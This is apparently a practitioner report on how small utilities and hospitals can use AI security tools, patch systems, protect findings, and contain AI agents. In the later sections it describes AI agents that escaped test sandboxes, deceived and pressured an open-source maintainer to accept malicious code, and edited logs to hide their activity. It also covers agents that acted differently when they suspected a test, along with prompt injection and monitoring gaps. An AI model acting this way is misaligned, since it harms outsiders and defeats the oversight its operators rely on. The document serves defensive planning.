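Someone who knows the work of the plant or ward should check the order of repairs before they begin. A model's ranking may not account for the fact that an old computer is the only one that can program the pacemakers, or that a pump it rated unimportant supplies a nearby hospital. The same person can move a flaw up the list if it would stop the operator from recovering after an attack, such as one that lets an intruder delete the backups.

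### Making one repair

Suppose the hospital's findings include a serious flaw in the server that sends drug dose limits to its infusion pumps. The manufacturer has released an updated version of the software. The IT manager first blocks office computers from connecting to the server, which reduces the danger while the rest of the work goes on.

The manager then asks the manufacturer whether the update is approved for this pump model and software version, what else it changes, and whether the hospital can undo it. The manager needs the answers in writing, because the support contract may depend on them. This takes about an hour of work, often spread over several days while the manager waits for replies.

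Next, a technician backs up the server's settings and dose limits and restores them on a spare computer to check that the copy works. That takes another hour. The technician installs the update on the spare computer and connects one pump from the maintenance store. A nurse runs the pump with water, measures the amount delivered, triggers an alarm and tries to enter a dose above the limit. The setup takes an hour and a half of staff time, but the hospital leaves it running for a week to see whether a scheduled task causes trouble.

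The manager chooses a two-hour maintenance window on a quiet night and tells the ward in advance. The pumps can run without the server, but nurses will have to check doses against a printed list. If restoring the backup takes 40 minutes, the technician must decide within the first 80 minutes whether to restore it. It's important to agree on that deadline beforehand because people working at two in the morning tend to believe that one more attempt will work.

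After the installation, staff need another half hour for two checks. The technician confirms that the flaw is gone by reading the version number and settings, without trying an exploit on a ward. The nurse confirms that the pumps still receive the right limits and sound their alarms. If anything is wrong, the technician restores the old version. Some firmware updates cannot be reversed. For those, the hospital should update a few pumps first and keep enough on the old version to run the ward.

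These steps add up to the six hours in the earlier calculation, and none of them involves writing the patch. A utility would follow the same steps for a PLC, with the contractor installing the patch while the pump is under manual control.

### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The update contained detection data, which CrowdStrike regularly sends to Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), Falcon expected 20 pieces of information and the update supplied 21. Falcon tried to read data outside the memory available to it, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had released four earlier updates of this type without trouble.

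CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the update didn't restore those devices, so technicians had to go to each one and repair it by hand, which took some organisations days.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured how the outage affected US hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. On July 19, 2024, they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to health records, medical images and fetal monitoring. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% of those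 measured by network address were down for more than 48 hours.

Tully and colleagues could not see inside the hospitals, so some of the disruptions may have had other causes, and some staff may have kept a system working even though its internet connection had failed. The study included only hospitals that use Epic, a common health record software, and did not measure harm to patients. CrowdStrike is still the likely cause of most failures, given their timing. In one set of scans, outages jumped from an average of six a day to 128.

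A hospital that tested every ordinary update on one device could still have lost its computers that day, because CrowdStrike sent this detection data to millions of machines at once. The company has since begun releasing such updates in stages and has given customers more control over when they install them. If a hospital had been able to delay the update by two hours on all but a few computers, it would have lost only those few. Delaying updates also delays protection against new attacks, but a two-hour delay adds little risk. An operator should ask its vendors which updates arrive automatically and whether it can delay them.

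Smaller mistakes also add up. If the hospital makes about 68 repairs a year and each has a 1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage that year is about 50%. If trials on one device catch four out of five bad repairs, the chance falls to about 13%. These rates are invented, but they show why a trial is worth the hour and a half it takes.

### Rules for medical devices

Manufacturers can always update a medical device for security, and FDA usually doesn't need to review a change made only for that purpose, according to an FDA fact sheet. Hospitals sometimes hear that regulations forbid these updates, which the fact sheet calls a myth. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) adds that most security patches are routine and that manufacturers don't need to notify the agency in advance.

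The manufacturer must show that the device still works safely after a software change, even if the flaw was in another company's product, such as Windows. The FDA accepts that hospitals may need to patch devices themselves, but recommends that they work closely with the manufacturer. A small hospital cannot practically test whether a patched ventilator still delivers the right pressure, so it should treat the manufacturer's approval as a requirement.

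Hospitals get more help from manufacturers with newer devices. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains a law that applies to internet-capable devices submitted for approval on or after March 29, 2023. Their manufacturers must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, provide updates and patches, and list the software components in the device. With that list, a hospital can check within minutes whether a device contains wolfSSL.

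The law does not apply to earlier submissions unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review. Many of the scanners and pumps in a rural hospital date from before the law took effect, so the hospital may have neither a component list nor a promise of patches. When it buys a replacement, it should ask for both and for the date updates will end.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act excludes regulated medical devices but generally covers the apps and online dashboards used with them, according to Medcrypt's *From QMSR to the EU CRA*. The act's mandatory vulnerability reporting began on September 11, 2026.

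### When no patch exists

If no patch is available, the operator needs a compensating control. The best ones keep attackers from reaching the weakness. A hospital can place an old scanner on its own part of the network and allow it to exchange data only with the image archive. A utility can put a controller behind a gateway or turn off a remote service that nobody uses. An intruder who gets into the archive or the gateway may still reach the device, so repairs to those systems become more urgent.

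Some controls limit the damage instead. In the town's bench test, a false setting could have kept the pump running until the water tower overflowed. The town could install a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water gets too high, wired to work without the PLC so that an attacker on the internet can't override it. The switch won't prevent someone from stopping the pump, so the operators still need to practise running the pump by hand.

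Watching a device more closely is the weakest option. It can shorten an attack only if someone reads the alarm and can act on it, so it suits the cooperative with outside monitoring better than the town where nobody reads the logs.

A compensating control can also save repair hours. If a gateway takes 12 hours to set up and protects against ten findings, each finding takes about an hour instead of six. Anthropic similarly advises network defenders that basic controls help without "depending on any single patch landing in time". Controls do need maintenance, though. A contractor may open the firewall for an afternoon's work and forget to close it, so every control should have a named owner and a date for the next check.

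### Whether AI-written patches remove the bottleneck

The backlog may be temporary if models can write patches as quickly as they find flaws, and there is good evidence for this among companies that own their code. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that explains each flaw it finds and prepares instructions for a patch. In the three weeks after its release, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, without waiting for volunteers.

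The tool has improved since then, because Anthropic made a much stronger model available in it in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Vendors that use such tools should be able to release patches sooner, which would benefit every utility and hospital that buys from them.

People still review what the models write. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries. Among those who used AI tools, 69% were satisfied, but respondents complained of false alarms and of tools that lacked information about their systems, and they checked the output before using it. Models have become far better at writing code since the survey was done in spring 2025, but they may still lack information about a particular hospital's systems, which the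 hospital has to supply.

An AI-written patch saves the operator almost no labour on equipment that belongs to a vendor, as the infusion pump example showed. It can save more on firewall rules and user accounts, which the operator controls. Suppose writing the change takes one of the six repair hours and a model does it instantly. The average finding then takes 5.5 hours instead of 6.4, and the hospital finishes its 120 findings in 16.5 months instead of 19. If the model also prepares the tests and the rollback plan, and this halves the repair time to three hours, the work takes 11 months.

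To finish all 120 findings in two months, the hospital could spend at most 40 minutes on each. It already needs an hour to check one, so it would miss the deadline even if repairs took no time. A model could speed up the checks too, but for anything that affects patients, a person still has to confirm what the device does and when the ward can spare it.

Faster patching by vendors may add to the operator's work. If a vendor uses a model to fix 40 flaws and releases the fixes in one tested update, the hospital needs about six hours to install it. If the vendor releases 40 separate updates, the hospital needs 240 hours, which is all the time it has for repairs in six months.

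## Protecting the findings and the data sent to the model

A hospital that needs 19 months to clear 120 findings has to keep the list secret for that long. The danger also grows faster than the list. If a hospital starts with *B* findings and repairs *c* a month, an average of *B*/2 are open for *B*/*c* months. That makes *B*²/(2*c*) "finding-months" in which a stolen copy would be useful to a thief. At 6.25 repairs a month, 12 findings produce about 12 finding-months and 120 produce about 1,150, so ten times as many findings create roughly a hundred times the exposure. This is another reason to begin with a narrow run.

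### What can leak

The files that staff send to the model can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the report. A firewall export shows which machines can connect to which. It may also contain passwords, which some devices save as plain text or in a scrambled form that free software can reverse. Staff can change a stolen password in minutes, but a plant's network layout may stay the same for ten years, so a stolen network plan can stay useful to an attacker for much longer.

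Hospital logs can contain patient data in unexpected places. An image archive may record a patient's name each time a doctor opens a scan, and the address of a page on the patient portal may include a record number. An agent also leaves records on the laptop that runs it, including the commands it tried and copies of the files it read. Staff may delete the report but forget to delete these records.

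### Who can keep a copy

The data can pass through several organisations, and most of them need much less than the full report.

| Recipient | What it needs | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Cleaned copies of settings or logs | Inputs and answers, for a time that depends on the account |
| Intermediary | The files and the full report | Its own copy, unless the contract requires deletion |
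| Equipment vendor | A description of the flaw in its product | That description, with no time limit |
| Insurer | Truthful answers about the operator's protections | Anything the operator sends |
| Government agency | Details of a threat or flaw that the operator chooses to share | An official record, sometimes with legal protection |

How long a model supplier keeps the data depends on the type of account. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping inputs and outputs from its strongest models for at least 30 days, or longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. Some businesses had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the supplier discards each exchange after processing it, but Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that these contracts did not cover the new models. It also relayed Anthropic's assurances that the company would not train new models on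 the data and would log every time an employee looked at it.

Anthropic reversed the policy less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had just announced a system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' inputs and outputs. Anthropic's replacement lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. This helps with secrecy but adds work that may be hard for a small hospital to staff. Alerts about possible misuse go to the customer, who needs people to read them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

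A small operator should assume that the supplier keeps its data for 30 days unless its contract promises better terms. An employee who pastes firewall rules into a personal Anthropic account puts them under consumer terms, and Anthropic has long kept inputs and outputs from its consumer plans.

An operator could avoid sending data to a supplier by running a downloadable model on its own computer. The best of these models are large, and a machine that can run one may cost more than a small utility spends on security in a year. An intermediary could run one for many operators more cheaply, but it would then hold all their data.

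Insurers are easier to deal with because they usually want to know whether protections exist, not how to defeat them. The operator can give the date of the last test and the number of serious findings still open. It must answer truthfully, since a false answer may give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. Alabdulkarim (2026), a security consultant writing for hospital trustees, advises boards to check their insurance for gaps in cover for AI-related incidents.

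The risk of a leak depends on how many copies exist as well as who holds them. Suppose five organisations each hold a copy and each has a 2% chance a year of leaking it. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in three years is 26% (1 − 0.98¹⁵). If three of the five delete their copies after the first year, it falls to about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). The 2% is hypothetical, but deleting copies lowers the risk whatever the true rate is.

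### Break-ins at suppliers

Suppliers and contractors get broken into, including the companies that develop the models. On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. They did not attack the Claude models. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws.

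Cathedral said the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders accessed a limited set of systems, but said they never reached source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic also said the systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, along with basic account records.

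The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, overstated the implications for national security, and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible and that ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced companies. Each has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

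If Anthropic's account is right, firewall rules that a utility's staff had sent only to the model would have been safe. A network plan they had emailed to a salesperson might not have been, because it would have been in the kind of system the agents reached. Operators should therefore keep sensitive files out of sales emails and support requests. Stolen contact details can also help a criminal write a convincing email to a utility about its AI account.

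An earlier case involved a longer chain of suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders used the restricted Mythos model with knowledge from a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers. Intruders had reached Mercor through a breach at LiteLLM, a software supplier, which was allegedly breached because one of its own suppliers had provided fake security credentials. A hospital that checked only Anthropic would have missed the weaknesses at these other companies.

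Suppliers can also miss their own mistakes. Anthropic and its testing partner unknowingly left models connected to the internet during tests. Those tests ran on equipment separate from customer data, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

None of these accounts mentions a stolen vulnerability report, and no confirmed leak of an AI-written one is widely known. That is only mildly reassuring, because AI-written reports are new and a thief has good reason to keep quiet. Attackers have stolen human-written reports. In October 2025, the network equipment company F5 disclosed that state-backed hackers had taken information about flaws it had not yet fixed, along with configuration details for a small share of its customers.

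### Patient data and HIPAA

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to hospitals and to their "business associates", the suppliers that handle identifiable patient data for them. If a hospital sends logs containing patients' names to a model, the model's supplier becomes a business associate, as does any monitoring firm that can read such logs. The hospital must have a signed business associate agreement with each supplier before sharing the data. The agreement limits how the supplier may use the data and requires it to report breaches.

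An existing agreement may not cover the model the hospital wants to use. According to *Covered Models*, customers with such an agreement can use Anthropic's strongest models only in certain configurations. The hospital should get the supplier to confirm in writing that the agreement covers that exact model and service, especially if it uses the model through another company's cloud.

A log can still fall under HIPAA after names are removed. One standard way to anonymize data is to remove 18 types of identifier, including patients' internet addresses and visit dates. A patient-portal log without those addresses and dates would be of little use for spotting an intruder. For a small hospital, it is usually simpler to leave those logs out and send firewall and login settings, which rarely contain patient data.

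As of December 2026, the long-standing HIPAA Security Rule is still in force. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that regulators' recent cases have focused on basic duties such as analysing risks, managing suppliers and responding to known vulnerabilities. A hospital that runs an AI tool and ignores the results may therefore create evidence against itself. Hospitals thus have reason to plan for repairs before they run the tool, but this is a poor reason to avoid looking for vulnerabilities, because the law already requires a thorough risk analysis.

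A stricter rule, proposed in January 2025, would require hospitals to keep network maps and to get written proof from suppliers every year that their protections are in place (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). The new date for final action is July 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that this is only a projection. Hospitals could reasonably ask suppliers for the yearly proof now. They would also need to protect the network maps, which would be very useful to an intruder.

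HIPAA gives hospitals a strong reason to encrypt. If a thief takes unencrypted patient data, the hospital must notify the patients within 60 days, and must also tell the press if more than 500 people in one state are affected. It generally doesn't have to do either if the data was properly encrypted and the thief did not get the key.

### Requests for public records

State public-records laws let anyone request a government body's documents, including a vulnerability report on a town-owned water system. The same may be true of a county hospital's reports. Customer-owned cooperatives and private companies usually fall outside these laws, though the details vary by state.

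Most states exempt security information from disclosure, but the exemptions work differently. Texas law makes computer network vulnerability reports confidential as a category. In Minnesota, an official has to determine that releasing the information would probably do substantial harm to security. Public bodies in Texas that want to withhold a record normally have ten business days to ask the attorney general for a ruling, a deadline that a two-person utility could easily miss.

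Exempting the report from disclosure may not help if the same facts appear elsewhere. A contractor's invoice might read "replace open modem at north tower", and the town council might discuss the invoice at a public meeting. Before the first run, the utility should ask the town's lawyer which exemption applies. It should then mark the report accordingly and use neutral wording such as "communications upgrade" in invoices and agendas. The council can still hear the cost and the number of serious problems at a public meeting, and the details in a closed session if state law allows one.

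### Federal protection for shared threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages organisations to warn each other and the government about threats. It exempts the shared information from public-records requests, limits liability for sharing it, and preserves legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. The act covers descriptions of a vulnerability as well as signs of an attack. It treats a town's water or power utility as a private entity, so the liability protection applies to the utility too. The sender must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

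As of early December 2026, the act is in force but due to expire on December 11. On December 8 the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it briefly (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years. Utilities, banks and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

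A lapse would not make sharing illegal, but operators would have to rely on other laws for protection. Information shared while the act was in force stays protected afterwards, so an operator should record when it shared something and with whom. A 2002 law with no expiry date also protects critical infrastructure information that an operator voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security and marks in the required way. Neither law justifies sending the whole report. The copy in a town's own files probably still depends on the state exemption for protection, and a warning to another utility needs far less detail than a full network plan.

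### Telling a vendor about an unknown flaw

An operator should first work out who is responsible for a flaw. If a modem forwards all traffic to a PLC, the fault is in the utility's settings, and the PLC's manufacturer can't fix it. If the PLC accepts commands without the password its owner set, the flaw is probably the manufacturer's and probably affects other towns too. The operator should check the manufacturer's published notices and confirm the problem on a spare device before reporting it, because vendors already receive many false alarms from AI tools.

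The operator should then report the flaw promptly, without waiting for its own repairs. Many vendors list a security address and an encryption key on their website. The report needs the product, software version, steps that cause the problem and likely effect, but not the town's name for the device, its network address or a diagram of the plant. The operator should ask when a fix will come and whether the vendor will warn other customers, and put a compensating control in place in the meantime.

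Vendors don't always warn customers about flaws they acknowledge. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agent tools but published no advisories. Without an advisory, an ordinary scanner won't flag the flaw, and customers on an old version may never learn about it.

If the vendor hasn't replied after a week, the operator can try again through the contractor who installed the equipment or the sector's information-sharing body. After two weeks without a reply, it should send the report to CISA, which contacts vendors on behalf of people who find flaws. A hospital can also tell FDA about a flaw in a medical device. These waiting times are suggestions, but a flaw that attackers are already using should go to CISA the same day.

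If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor. Other owners can then learn about the flaw, but so can attackers, while the operator's system is still vulnerable. The compensating control must therefore be operating long before publication. The operator should not publish the details itself. If an intermediary ran the tool, the contract should name who reports to vendors so that neither party assumes the other has done it.

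### Handling the data step by step

The invented 25-bed hospital wants a model to check whether an outsider could reach its infusion pump server from the internet. The hours in the table are estimates for the first run.

| Step | Hours | Can the three IT staff do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question and the files | 1 | Yes |
| Remove secrets and patient data | 4 | Yes, for settings |
| Agree terms with the supplier | 2 | No, an administrator has to sign and a lawyer should read the terms |
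| Encrypt the report and restrict access | 1 | Yes |
| Destroy old copies and record the repairs | 2 | Yes, once somebody has checked how long the law requires records |

These ten hours come out of the 40 the hospital has for repairs, so in the first month it can handle between four and five findings instead of six. Later runs should take less time because the contract will already be in place.

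The model needs only the files relevant to the question, in this case the firewall rules and the remote-access settings, not the staff directory or last year's logs. If the answer is unclear, the IT manager can send another file later, but can't be sure of getting back one already sent.

A technician then searches the files for passwords, encryption keys and account names, and replaces them with labels. A rule that lets a vendor's address reach the pump server might become "VENDOR-1 (public) may connect to PUMP-SERVER (internal)". Each label must mean the same thing throughout, or the model can't follow a connection from one rule to the next. The hospital keeps the list that matches labels to real names. A second person checks the cleaned files. Staff shouldn't use the supplier's model to clean them, because it would have to read the secrets to remove them.

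Cleaning the files can remove details the model needs to find a weakness. Without the passwords, it can't identify factory defaults, and if labels replace the addresses, it may miss that a supposedly internal machine has a public address. Staff can check the passwords against the manufacturers' published defaults themselves and mark every address as public or internal. If the model still can't answer the question from the cleaned files, the hospital can restore one detail at a time.

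The contract should state how long the supplier keeps inputs and answers, whether it trains on them, which other companies handle them, and how quickly it will report a breach. It should also require the supplier to delete the data when the contract ends and confirm the deletion in writing. A small hospital can rarely negotiate these terms with a large AI company, but it can compare the types of account the company offers and refuse one that keeps too much data. An intermediary that serves hundreds of operators has more bargaining power. For hospitals, ASPR recommends a 2026 guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council on managing the risks of AI suppliers.

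The hospital should encrypt the finished report, store it away from the main network, and let only the IT manager and one deputy open it. An intruder who gets into a shared drive will look for this kind of document. Staff should send the password separately from the file, and not by email. The technician who updates the pump server needs the task and the deadline, but not the steps for breaking in. In a town with two plant operators, a paper copy in a locked cabinet may be the best choice, since nobody can steal it over the internet.

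Once a repair has passed its checks, the hospital can destroy the exploit and the detailed steps, including copies on the agent's laptop and at the intermediary. It should not delete everything, because HIPAA requires hospitals to keep security documentation for six years, and a town may have to keep its records under a state schedule or because someone has already requested them. A short entry with the date, device, type of problem and repair will usually be enough, but the hospital's lawyer should confirm this before anyone destroys the full report. Old backups may still contain the deleted files, so staff need to know when those backups expire.

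## Limiting and monitoring the AI agent

Cleaned files and an encrypted report protect an operator's data, but an agent with attack skills also runs commands. Someone has to limit what those commands can reach and notice when one goes wrong. Several of the best-equipped AI testers failed to do this in 2026, and their accounts of those failures are a useful guide to the controls a small operator needs.

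### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the UK's AISI was measuring the cyber skills of seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to see everything the models could do.

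In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent left the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

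This went on between July 25 and July 28. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked, so AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Faulty instructions in some runs had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. In October AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It had already paused its riskiest tests. After tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, it resumed most of its testing in the week it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).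 According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed.

### How far this applies to a vetted product

Using an ordinary model to read a hospital's firewall rules is very different from AISI's test. Safety filters would probably have blocked much of the attack in that test if they had been on, and AISI has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. An agent can also read a settings file easily by legitimate means, so there is little need for it to try another route.

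Developers lift some safeguards for vetted defenders, so an operator approved for an offensive-tier model works under conditions closer to those in the test. Trying to break into a network is also the kind of hard task on which the agent misbehaved. The operator still decides whether to give the agent open internet access and whether anyone monitors it.

Newer models seem to behave better, but it's unclear by how much. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges with the cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement was smaller in Anthropic's own simulations, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30%, according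 to eWeek.

The newer Claude models also recognised more often that researchers were testing them, so they might do worse when they don't suspect a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it reasoned that the responses it received were fabricated, so the 32% figure is hard to interpret. An operator should probably expect a current model to stay within its limits on most runs, and set up controls for the runs when it doesn't.

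### OpenAI's agents and US government websites

In late September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents reportedly accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026). The Irish Times reports that this happened without the company's knowledge (*OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of the agents' internet access during training and testing (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026).

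The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, describes another case that summer in which OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work, during a test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different technical causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

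If OpenAI can miss what its own agents are doing, a water utility shouldn't count on its supplier to notice a problem during a test of the utility's network.

### Controls for a small operator

The first control is a one-page written scope that lists the addresses the agent may test, the permitted hours, the forbidden actions and the people who can stop it. Staff should put the same limits in the agent's instructions and add that finding nothing is an acceptable result, since the agent may otherwise try unintended routes to produce a finding.

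Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much such instructions help by replaying the July attack with a simulated internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model uses to continue a long task. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that attacking would harm a real person. Adding an explicit order not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 samples, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 30%. The order might work better in the original instructions, where an operator would normally put it. Writing down the scope is worthwhile, but it can't be the only protection.

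The agent also needs its own account, with read-only access to the systems in scope. If it used the IT manager's login, it could do whatever the manager can, and staff couldn't tell from the log which of them had done what. Microsoft's assessments found that rural hospitals were weak at separating administrators' accounts, so many would have to fix that first. If the agent's account expires at five o'clock, the agent can't use it overnight. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.

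Outside an agreed live test, the agent's computer should have no route to the running plant or to clinical equipment, where even a normally harmless scan can freeze a device. Unplugging the network cable is safer than relying on a firewall rule, which the agent might get around. Practical barriers help even when a model ignores its scope. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the 100 simulated challenges, the main reason in its recorded reasoning was a practical obstacle. For the newer Claude models, the main reason was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

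As in the town's bench test, staff should block every internet connection except the one to the model. They can first download any tools the agent needs. They should also turn off web search in the model's service, because it could bring in outside pages through the permitted connection. Telling the agent that it is offline does not replace the block. Claude was told it was offline in the tests that Anthropic and its partner accidentally connected to the internet.

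A person should approve any step that logs in to another system, installs software, runs an exploit, changes a value or sends a message to an outsider. The approver needs to see the exact command and its target, because the agent's explanation may be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and all the invalid reasons they observed supported continuing the attack. Too many requests make approval useless. An approver can check 15 requests against the scope in three hours, but 150 would leave little more than a minute for each, and the approver would probably start approving them without reading.

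The log should record and timestamp every command, target, reply and approval, and staff should store it where the agent can't alter it. After someone publicly challenged its code during the July incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The commands are better evidence than the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model used faulty reasoning to justify its actions.

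The last control is a way to stop the agent quickly. Closing its window may not be enough, because it may have started other programs that keep running. The person in charge should be able to end the program, disable the account and disconnect the computer without calling the supplier. At ten operations a second, the limit in the *PLCBench* tests, an agent can perform 300 operations if it is stopped after 30 seconds and 36,000 if it is stopped after an hour. Limiting it to one operation every ten seconds reduces those totals to three after 30 seconds and 360 after an hour.

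Staff can test all seven controls before a run.

| Control | Test before the run | Can an outside firm set it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Ask a colleague who didn't write it whether a particular device is in scope | It can draft the scope, but the operator must approve it |
| Separate account | Log in with it and try to change a setting, which should fail | Yes |
| No route to live equipment | From the agent's computer, try to reach a spare laptop on the plant or ward network | Yes, with someone who knows the cabling |
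| No open internet | Try an ordinary website, then check that the model still answers | Yes |
| Human approval | Have the agent request a harmless step, refuse it, and check that nothing happens | It can set up the requests, but the operator's staff should decide |
| Complete log | Look for the earlier tests in it | Yes |
| Stop | Stop the agent in the middle of a harmless task and check that its account no longer works | Yes, but the operator's staff must be able to use it alone |

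The controls work best together. Suppose an agent goes outside its scope in 12% of difficult runs and staff misconfigure the internet block in 5% of setups. If the two are independent, both problems occur in 0.6% of difficult runs, or about one in 170. If testing the block catches four out of five mistakes, that falls to about one in 830. The 12% comes from a test designed to provoke an attack and the other rates are invented, so the result is only a rough illustration.

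The Australian guidance likewise warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers testing and refers readers to a companion publication, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, for the broader risks of deploying and operating agents.

### Misleading text in scanned files

An agent may also follow text in a file that looks like an instruction. A model receives both its actual instructions and the file's contents as text, and it may not reliably tell them apart. Security specialists call it prompt injection when someone plants such text deliberately. The agent in the July incident tried prompt injection on other AI systems.

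In a hospital, an intruder might leave a note in a settings file claiming that a dangerous rule is approved and needs no report. Some logs also record text that strangers have typed, so an outsider may be able to get text to the model without breaking in. Even an honest comment can mislead the model. If a contractor once wrote that a connection was "temporary and already checked," the model might overlook it even though it has stayed open for six years.

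Models are getting better at resisting planted instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan. But attackers can keep trying new wording, so a good test result doesn't rule out a successful attack. Anthropic also reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

The agent's permissions largely determine how much harm such text can do. If the agent can only read copies of files, the likely damage is a false or incomplete report. An agent that can also change the firewall might open it to an attacker. Reading files and making changes should therefore be separate jobs with separate accounts, and a person should check each finding before anyone acts on it.

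Staff can also check whether the review missed anything. They can run it again after removing comments and other free text, and have a person examine any differences between the two reports. They can also add an obviously dangerous rule to the copy. If the report omits that rule, the review is unreliable, whether or not anyone tampered with the file.

### The hours needed for supervision

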